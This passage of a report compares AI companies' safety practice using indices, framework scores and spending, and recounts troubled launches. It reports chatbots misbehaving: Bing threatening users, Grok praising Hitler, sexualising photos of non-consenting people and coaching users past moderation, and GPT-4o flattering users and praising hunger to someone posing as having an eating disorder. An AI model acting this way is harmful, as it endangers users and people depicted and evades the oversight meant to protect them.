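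Late entrants' models can be compared with the leaders' on calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Testers ask a model very hard academic questions and have it rate its confidence in each answer; an error of zero is perfect. In Meta's July results, Muse Spark's error had fallen from 50.3 to 23.4, slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.8's 26.5 and much lower than GPT-5.5's 44.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50.4. On the Center for AI Safety's version of the test, Grok 4.3 had an error of 42.5, about the same as GPT-5.5, and Qwen's was 66.3.

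A developer can lower this error fairly easily by making a model sound less sure of everything. Giving it more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones is harder. Meta's Muse did improve at this, rising from 58.7 to 70.2 on a measure where 50 is no better than chance, which is close to Claude's 71.4.

Google also seems to have improved at this. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest calibration error in Meta's July comparison, while the Gemini 4 models guessed far less than their rivals in the autumn test. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two tests are different. Still, a lab's rank in one season's results does not reliably predict its rank in the next.

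## Ratings of company safety practice, and what is known about safety spending

Several organisations rate AI companies on who can stop a launch, whether outsiders check the company's work, and what it has promised to do when a safety test goes badly. Tests of a finished model can't measure these practices. Frontier labs usually score higher than late entrants, but none of these labs scores well, and the ratings depend heavily on what each company chooses to publish.

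### How the AI Safety Index works

The broadest of these ratings is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators. These include whether a company pays people who find safety flaws in its models and whether it lets outside experts test a model before release.

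The indicators fall into six domains. One of them, "existential safety," covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F, each covering the domains they knew best. They judged the companies against fixed standards rather than ranking them against each other, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains.

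| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
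| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

A C for a safety framework means that the company has outlined the main risks and its precautions, but lacks clear thresholds or doesn't make clear who decides what. Even the leaders therefore fall well short of what the reviewers consider adequate. No company ran a controlled experiment to test whether its flagship model makes people better at causing serious harm, and almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. A late entrant that copied the leaders' practices would have the same gaps.

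Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its worries. A less worried panel might have given higher grades, but probably in much the same order. Excluding the existential safety domain, where such worries should matter most, the three frontier labs' published letter grades are still about 1.5 points above those of Meta, Alibaba and xAI. Including that domain barely changes the gap.

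Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint is fair for some indicators, such as protection against fine-tuning. But a company can publish a safety framework however it releases its models, and Meta published one while it was still releasing its weights.

### Whether richer late entrants score better

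The average ratings suggest that richer companies have a small advantage and frontier labs a much larger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32. The richer late entrants, Meta, Alibaba and xAI, average 0.95. Z.ai and DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France, which have far less money, average 0.56.

Six companies are too few to show that wealth caused the 0.39 difference between the richer and poorer late entrants. If wealth had no effect, the richer group would still lead by at least this much about 15% of the time, because 3 of the 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three put the first group that far ahead. Meta accounts for about half of the gap. Alibaba and xAI average 0.76, less than Z.ai's 0.88.

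The groups also differ in nationality. Two of the three richer companies are American, and none of the poorer ones is. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so some of Meta's advantage may come from that law.

Disclosure is a bigger problem, because the institute can't inspect a company's internal practices and admits that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. It surveyed all nine companies, and the five that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) hold the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and a rich company can more easily spare the staff to do it.

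The safety ranking of the frontier labs does not match their financial resources either. Google ranks third, although it paid for its AI work out of an enormous advertising business while OpenAI and Anthropic were raising funds from investors.

Meta and xAI are both rich, but since the previous edition in December 2025, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth while xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Their grades changed somewhat less than their ranks, with Meta going from a D to a D+ and xAI from a D to an F.

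Reviewers credited Meta with more internal and external testing and a more detailed framework. In its survey answers, Meta listed eight outside organisations that had worked on Muse Spark, including Apollo Research, the security firm Irregular and the consultancy Deloitte. It also gave testers a version of the model without its refusal training, which makes it easier to see what the model can do. A company with enough money can arrange this kind of testing quickly. But reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent among its staff.

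Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure connecting dangerous test results to release decisions. Harm from its products also lowered its grade. This was the first edition for which xAI did not answer the survey, so some of the drop in its grade may reflect missing information. Still, xAI could have paid for the same tests as Meta, so the difference between them probably reflects their priorities.

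### Microsoft and Amazon in a comparison of safety frameworks

The index omits Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. For Microsoft and Amazon, the best substitute is a comparison of written safety frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk, graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

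Researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and took a weighted average. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

| Framework | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
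|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best practices combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

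The Abu Dhabi company G42 scored 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework. The chipmaker Nvidia scored 16%. Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%), which are all much smaller than Microsoft or Amazon, scored lowest. These scores are slightly better evidence for an effect of wealth than the index is, although they may only show that big companies are better at writing policies.

Microsoft and Amazon have average scores. Microsoft scored a little higher than Google DeepMind on treating risks and twice as high on governance, but only 7% on identifying risks. That would fit an old company with more experience with compliance than with thinking about what a new kind of AI might do.

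The combined figure in the last row is the most useful result for late entrants. Stelling and colleagues took the best score any company had earned on each criterion and calculated that a framework with all of those features would score 54%, three times the median. Frameworks are public, so a latecomer could read all twelve in a week and adopt the best commitment from each. On this evidence, late entrants have mostly not used this advantage, though it is one of the easiest to gain from entering late.

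Lack of money probably doesn't explain these gaps. The largest is in governance, where the missing items include a senior executive responsible for risk and a role for internal auditors. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft and Amazon have had audit departments for decades. A more plausible explanation is that companies avoid firm commitments because they limit what a company can do later. California's law also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep the wording loose.

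The scores are out of date because they cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026, and Meta's framework before its April 2026 rewrite. They also measure only the wording of these documents. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind because Google's text contains more qualifications, but Google scores well above Meta on the index, which also counts testing and research.

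A company may also ignore its own written commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 without a model card, the document that usually summarizes a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing those results. The final version of xAI's framework dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks.

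Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored the transparency of 13 developers on 100 indicators, many of them about training data and how people use the models. The average score was 41, down 17 points from the year before. Alibaba scored 26, and xAI tied for last place with 14.

But the top score, 95, went to IBM, a large, old company that is not considered a frontier lab. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than those that sell to consumers, probably because business customers ask for documentation before they buy. If so, Microsoft and Amazon may face more pressure than Meta to document their models. Yet Amazon, like Google and OpenAI, disclosed none of the basic facts about its models that the index covers, such as their size.

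Companies can also become less open quickly. Meta's score on Stanford's index fell by 29 points in a year, and OpenAI's fell by 14. Among the six companies scored every year, they fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. The index measures disclosure, so a lower score doesn't mean that Meta's models became less safe, but less disclosure makes their safety harder for outsiders to check.

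None of the three ratings covers Apple, possibly because its models are too weak or too dependent on Google to interest the raters. As a result, no independent body has graded the safety practices behind Siri AI.

### Weaker promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute compared successive versions of the companies' safety frameworks and found that all three frontier labs, and Meta, had retreated from earlier promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. A company that copies the leaders' frameworks now would therefore adopt weaker promises than one that copied them in 2023.

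| Company | Earlier promise | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training of larger models whenever safety measures fall behind | Delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Release only models that pose a "medium" risk or less after safeguards | Halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards, with room to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
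| Google DeepMind | Put release or development on hold | No such promise (an intermediate version said it "may" do so) |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical level and withhold release at the high level | Develop or release "with mitigations" |

Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what several developers do, so strict precautions by one company could be counterproductive if its rivals don't take them. Race models give this argument some support. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the precautions a leader can take without being overtaken are proportional to its lead, and Anthropic's new wording comes close to making that limit part of its policy.

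This lets late entrants affect safety beyond their own products. If Meta or Microsoft catches up, Anthropic's promise to delay lapses. Under OpenAI's wording, a reckless release by any rival could give OpenAI a reason to relax its own rules. One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and commitments that depend on what rivals do could spread a retreat from one company to others.

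Another reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further, saying in comments the Future of Life Institute published with the grades that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That seems to overstate what the frameworks allow, since they still call for safeguards. A company can also stop without having promised to. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 under the weaker version of its rules.

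Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version of the company's framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, as "significantly updated and more rigorous". The framework adds loss of control to the risks Meta assesses, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It requires Meta to test models before and after applying protections, and it covers both open and closed releases. Meta also promises to publish a safety report that explains each decision to deploy and states where the tests fell short.

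Those additions are real. Meta now tells outsiders more about its decisions, and the reports on Muse Spark included results that made the company look bad. But the new framework binds Meta less than the old one, which contained two outcomes that stopped a model. The new one replaces both with a judgement about whether the mitigations are good enough. The index's reviewers complained that the thresholds for that judgement are undisclosed and that the board has no stated power over deployment.

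The other late entrants have committed to less. In its framework, xAI still promises to shut a system down fully until the company has a more targeted response, but it names nobody with the authority to do so. Alibaba has published no framework of its own, although it has signed a general set of Chinese industry commitments.

### Capital spending and safety spending

Large safety budgets would be the clearest sign that money made late entrants safer. None of the companies compared here publishes its total spending on safety, although companies tell investors how much they will spend on data centres and chips.

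In October, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta forecast a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in capital spending for 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026). The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The forecasts cover each whole company, so Amazon's includes warehouses as well as data centres.

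Published research is the closest thing to a common measure of companies' safety work. The Future of Life Institute counts papers published since 2023 that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI.

| Company | Capital spending forecast for 2026 | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Money for outside safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Not counted | Not assessed |
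| Google | $195–205 billion | 40 | $5–15 million a year |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Not counted | Not assessed |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 9 | No programme found |
| Anthropic | Not in Fitzgerald's list | 46 | Fellowships and research credits |
| OpenAI | Not in Fitzgerald's list | 28 | $7.5 million to one fund, plus research credits |
| Alibaba | Not in Fitzgerald's list | 4 | No programme found |
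| xAI | Not in Fitzgerald's list | 0 | No programme found |

Google plans to spend about 1.4 times as much as Meta on capital and has published more than four times as many safety papers. Anthropic, a start-up for most of this period, has published more than either. The three frontier labs have published 114 papers in total, and the other six companies in the index have published 13. All 13 come from Meta and Alibaba, so this kind of research may require money, but money isn't enough on its own, since xAI also has it and has published none of these papers.

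The count gives a paper that took a year the same weight as one that took a month, and it misses good safety work that companies don't publish. The institute leaves out papers on false answers, so the count covers research on severe risk rather than everyday reliability. It also omits Microsoft and Amazon, although Microsoft's researchers publish on safety, including the work on breaking refusals with a single training prompt.

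Meta published five qualifying papers in 2024, one in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026. Meta was rebuilding its AI group after Llama 4 in 2025, so the drop that year might mean that catching up took researchers away from safety, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

Support for outsiders is tiny compared with capital spending. Google DeepMind's fund would give out at most $15 million a year, about 75 cents for every $10,000 of Google's capital spending. Grants are only one part of a safety budget, though, and Google probably spends far more on its own safety staff. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to OpenAI, has promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year. That money covers both health research and protecting society from AI's risks, and the institute's report doesn't give the split.

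Staff numbers would be a better guide, and the institute asked companies for them. Only Z.ai gave a figure, saying it had more than ten people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but didn't give their size. It is therefore impossible to tell whether Meta, with its large budget, employs more safety researchers than Anthropic or far fewer.

No company in the table publishes the share of its computing power that it uses for safety either. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of very powerful AI, but it disbanded the team the next year. Gan's model of the AI race assumes that 5% is used for safety, and outsiders cannot check whether any real company uses more or less.

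The legal penalties are small compared with these sums. Meta's capital spending is about $16 million an hour, so a $1 million fine under California's law would equal about four minutes of it.

### Microsoft's call for government tests

In September 2026, with its own MAI models already on the market, Microsoft opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for how they should behave (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had published similar documents years earlier, so Microsoft could study those first. Outsiders can object before the code is final, but the draft doesn't yet commit Microsoft to much.

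Three months later, Microsoft asked for rules that it couldn't change by itself. *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes legally required government testing of "frontier-defining" models before release. Microsoft also wants the US government to have the power to halt the release of a model the government considers too dangerous, according to Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027.

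Microsoft favors starting with the most advanced models because their abilities may be new, so developers understand the risks less well. It adds that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack, which matters for judging whether a model could help build a weapon. Microsoft also argues that AI is improving faster than society's ability to keep people safe, and it cites loss-of-control incidents from the previous six months.

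Smith also has a commercial reason to want rules, since clear ones would help Microsoft as a seller of AI whether or not they improved safety. In July, The Next Web's *Microsoft's Brad Smith* (2026) quoted him saying that "without rules, businesses can't plan". The US government had just set up voluntary pre-release reviews, and Smith told Fortune (2026) that it "doesn't have the tools it needs".

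Compulsory testing would apply to the leading labs first. Reuters' *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) describes the target as the most advanced models, most of which come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Microsoft's best base model is still somewhat behind OpenAI's. If a government test delayed a leader by two months, Microsoft would have two more months to catch up, and its own model might not need the test at all.

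The proposal may still be sincere. Microsoft earns money by selling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so delays to those models would hurt it too. The plan would also require cloud providers, of which Microsoft is one of the largest, to find out who is using powerful models. Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 some computing power might belong in a national laboratory rather than at "a company like Microsoft". The tests would also apply to Microsoft's own models if they reach the frontier.

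Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, sees Microsoft's plan as an attempt to shut out smaller rivals. The plan's customer checks could have that effect, since a small cloud company would find them harder to afford, but the testing proposal mostly wouldn't. According to Constantin, it would apply only at the "true frontier" and exclude open-weight models, because Microsoft doesn't want to impose rules that smaller developers can't meet.

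Those exemptions could also leave late entrants' safeguards untested. Microsoft expects dangerous abilities to spread beyond the frontier and wants governments to strengthen defences before that happens. Exempting later models makes sense if the main purpose of testing is to learn what a new level of AI can do. But two models with similar abilities can have very different safeguards, as the scores for dangerous virology questions showed. A government that tested only the first model at each level would learn what later models might be able to do, but not whether they would refuse to do it.

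## Launches made under pressure to catch up

Several late entrants' launches went badly, which seems to support the view that followers rush. Launches show what companies did when they thought a rival was pulling ahead, while ratings and safety frameworks describe how a company is supposed to prepare a product.

Safety failures at launch can come from product choices as well as haste. A company acts in haste when it shortens testing or overrides the results to release a product sooner. It makes a product choice when it decides what the product should permit, for instance by setting looser rules that may attract users. More time before launch would help with failures caused by haste, but would do little about behaviour the company had already decided to allow.

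### Bing, Bard and AI Overviews

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that day that "the race starts today" and told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

Microsoft had some warning of what followed. In November 2022, a user in India complained on the company's support forum about a rude test version that called itself Sydney. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had also advised Microsoft to go slowly. The model was GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release under its own name until five weeks after the Bing launch, so Microsoft couldn't learn from public failures of OpenAI's version.

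In long conversations, Bing threatened some users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Ten days after launch, Microsoft limited each chat to five questions, then raised the limit in steps over the following months. Stratechery judged that Bing had gained little if any ground from AI, so Microsoft seems to have benefited very little from rushing.

Google announced Bard a day before the Bing event. An advertisement for it included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google had employees test the chatbot before opening it to the public in March. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that one of them had called it "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch. Google released Bard as an "experiment" and six months later added a button for checking its answers against search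 results.

AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, are a weaker example of haste. Google released them to all US users in May 2024, after about a year of testing with volunteers. They still told people to put glue on pizza and to eat a small rock every day. Google traced the errors largely to jokes and satire that the system treated as fact, and to odd questions that few people had asked before. Sixteen days after the launch, Google announced more than a dozen changes, including less use of humorous pages and forum posts. A longer trial might not have found these faults if the volunteers kept asking ordinary questions.

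### Llama 4 and the rebuilding of Meta's AI group

Meta was under visible pressure when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published strong, cheap open-weight models in January, and The Information reported that Meta had assembled teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

The best-known problem with the release concerned LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous answers. Meta submitted a version tuned for conversation, which came second. The downloadable version later placed 32nd. Meta made both versions, so it must have known they differed. This was therefore a decision about how to present the model rather than a fault that testing had missed.

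Llama 4's misleading leaderboard entry shows that a company under pressure may present its test results in a flattering way, which is a reason for caution about any safety score that a company reports for itself. The entry is poor evidence that a hurried model harms its users, because it was not a deployment failure.

Meta's response took a year. It delayed a larger flagship model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally wrote to hundreds of researchers and engineers, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Stratechery. He was recruiting for a new team of about 50 people. Some candidates hesitated because, after repeated restructuring, it was unclear who was in charge. Stratechery's author took the "seeming speed and desperation" of the hiring as a sign that AI threatened Meta's main business more than he had thought. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from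 the enlarged AI division.

Meta hired quickly after Llama 4 but took twelve months to release its next flagship model, Muse Spark. By July 2026, Muse Spark's second version matched the leading models on many safety tests. A rich company can evidently respond to an embarrassing launch by spending heavily and waiting, at least when the problem was the model's quality.

### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

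Four months after Meta released Llama 4, Reuters revealed a much more serious problem in the company's rules for its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rules, an internal document of more than 200 pages, set out what staff and contractors should accept from the chatbots. The document permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters report. A chatbot could praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, but not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

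The pressure behind Meta's chatbots began before Llama 4's failure. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg had pushed staff to loosen the chatbots' restrictions, telling them he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and wouldn't miss out again. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. Reuters reported in August that Zuckerberg had criticised managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring.

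Meta also had warnings from inside and outside the company. Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Zuckerberg about the chatbots in September 2023. Meta's child-safety staff objected to romantic chatbots in early 2024, according to documents from a New Mexico lawsuit that Reuters described in January 2026. Meta replied that the state had picked the documents selectively and that Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit chats away from younger users.

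The rules are hard to attribute to haste. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them, as had its chief ethicist. They were also detailed enough to specify that if a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift covering herself with her hands, the chatbot could show her holding an enormous fish instead. The people who wrote rules this detailed had time to consider what a chatbot should say to a child.

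Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on sexual roleplay with minors inconsistently. Senior staff may have approved a very long document without reading every example. Approving rules for children's conversations without reading them closely would still be a serious failure, but a different one from running out of time.

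Meta removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them, but it declined to share the new version. It had not revised other passages that Reuters questioned. One let a chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and another let it write a knowingly false story about a living British royal if it added a disclaimer.

Meta later added protections for teenagers in stages. At the end of August 2025 it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and to stop discussing self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with them. It also limited which AI characters they could use. In October it promised controls that would let parents switch off one-to-one chats with those characters. In January 2026 it announced that teenagers would lose access to the characters on all its apps until a new version with parental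 controls was ready, though they could still use the main Meta AI assistant.

After deleting the worst rules, Meta took about five months to withdraw its chatbot characters from teenagers, the users most at risk. It could have done so on the first day, since teenagers didn't depend on the characters for anything essential. Concern about chatbots and children also extended to the frontier labs. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Google's parent as well as Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots.

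### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI's first major failure came in the week it launched a flagship model. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly", and xAI planned to present Grok 4 five days later.

Grok had already gone wrong in May, when it began to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions, and promised constant monitoring and measures to stop employees from changing them without permission.

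Late on 7 July, xAI updated code that controlled how Grok replied to posts on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI said the update had brought back old instructions by mistake. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were "politically correct". Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies.

The update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot's replies. If the company was monitoring Grok constantly, as it had promised in May, either the monitoring didn't detect the posts or nobody acted on them quickly. xAI deleted posts, removed the old code and published the new instructions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), it also said that it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts. A company can add such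 a check just as easily before a launch.

Musk's explanations differed from his company's. He first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, in a post that Maginative reproduces, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the instructions, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was right, removing the old code dealt with the trigger but left the underlying tendency in place.

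Before xAI explained the faulty update, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that it was an early release of Grok 4. xAI's account doesn't support that guess. In comments carried by Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Ringer also predicted that a real fix would probably need retraining, and that xAI would have time only for filters and changed instructions if it kept to its schedule. xAI did keep to its schedule, and presented Grok 4 the day after it switched off Grok's replies.

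The failure came from both haste and a deliberate choice. Nobody at xAI seems to have wanted a chatbot that praised Hitler, and better testing of the update would probably have caught the problem. But xAI had told the chatbot to offend people, because Musk wanted it to be less politically correct than his rivals' chatbots. The failure did xAI little commercial harm. Within a week, the US Defense Department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

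### Grok's sexualised images of real people

xAI's second failure affected far more people, and it built up over months. In August 2025 the company released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode for sexual content. Within weeks fifteen consumer and privacy groups asked state and federal authorities to investigate, in the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025). They warned that people would use it to make intimate images without consent.

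The generator was at first a separate app with some obstacles to using photos of real people, according to the federation's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). In late 2025 X put the editing tools inside the social network. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a stranger could then take a photo from someone's post, sexualise it and share the result on the same service. This product design decision made the abuse that the groups had predicted much easier.

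The companies did little to assess the danger. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users.

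By the end of December, users were asking Grok to undress women and girls in photos on X, often by putting them in bikinis. Musk joined the trend on 31 December by posting a Grok image of himself in a bikini, according to StateScoop's account of a lawsuit by the city of Baltimore. Bryant reports in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* that users could at one point make and share more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour.

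The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted millions of sexualised images on X in December and January, and that about 23,000 of them depicted children. Vergnolle gives 23,000 as a minimum, but the Center extrapolated it from a sample, so the true number could be higher or lower, though even a much lower number would be appalling.

xAI first limited the image features on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the images, but Virginia's attorney general later complained that it also let the company profit from them. In mid-January xAI restricted the editing of photos and said it would block images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". Musk explained that with adult content switched on, Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones.

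These measures didn't solve the problem. Reuters tested Grok in February and found that it still sexualised images of people even when the user warned that those people had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. Virginia's investigators found that moderation was inconsistent and that Grok would tell users which words to avoid to get past it.

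SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, blames the users. X's safety team says these users deliberately broke the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Some did, and the company is suing at least two people it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. But the explanation doesn't fit Reuters' test, in which the users stated the problem openly and Grok complied anyway.

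Virginia and Oregon, which sued on 23 November, make the strongest claim about motive. They allege that the companies deliberately kept Grok's guardrails weak to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a French summary of a WIRED report. The complaints cite safety instructions that told Grok to assume good faith and said that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. Vergnolle likewise argues that the guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

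If the states prove this, Grok will be the clearest example of a company lowering its safety standards because it was behind. No court has ruled on the claim yet, and the plaintiffs have chosen the evidence that suits them. The public record so far establishes only that xAI chose to offer sexual content, that X chose to make photo editing easy, and that both continued after consumer groups had described the likely result. In January, 35 state attorneys general called some of this behaviour "a feature, not a bug", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*.

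### What regulators have done about Grok

Governments reacted within days of the image scandal, but eleven months later few had imposed lasting consequences.

| Authority | Action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok in January | Lifted the blocks within weeks |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation in January | No decision |
| Ofcom (Britain's media regulator) | Opened an investigation of X in January | Deciding whether X broke the law; X has changed its age checks |
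| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Found in June that X and xAI had broken privacy law | Cannot fine the companies or order them to comply |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued in November under consumer protection laws | Cases unresolved |

The Canadian case went furthest and also showed the limits of the regulator's power. The privacy commissioner recommended that X suspend Grok until it had full privacy safeguards, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). The companies disputed the findings and said they had already removed illegal content and restricted the tool. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called in a news release for a new law that would let it issue fines and binding orders.

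After Ofcom's investigation found that some X users could see pornography without proving their age, X changed its systems to block them. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom is now focusing on illegal content and on how X handles complaints.

The American lawsuits could cost more. Popular AI notes that the maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. If a court found 1,000 wilful violations, the maximum would be $2.5 million in Virginia and $25 million in Oregon. Those sums are small for a company as large as SpaceX, but the total depends on what the courts count as a violation. Both states are also seeking injunctions, which could force the company to change how the image editor works.

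Claims Journal reports that more than a dozen lawsuits by individuals are pending. One plaintiff, the British MP Jess Asato, is suing over sexualised images of herself. SpaceX argues that obviously fictitious AI images can't breach anyone's right to privacy. If courts agree, victims will have to rely more on laws about the images themselves. The EU's new ban on AI "nudification" tools began to apply in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that another law will help much if the Commission doesn't enforce the existing one.

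### OpenAI's over-flattering update

OpenAI was the clear leader in consumer chatbots in April 2025, although many rivals were trying to catch up. Its worst launch of that spring is therefore a useful comparison with launches by companies that were behind.

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and supported impulsive decisions. When a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote some that praised hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. ChatGPT had so many users that even a rare response of this kind could have reached many vulnerable people.

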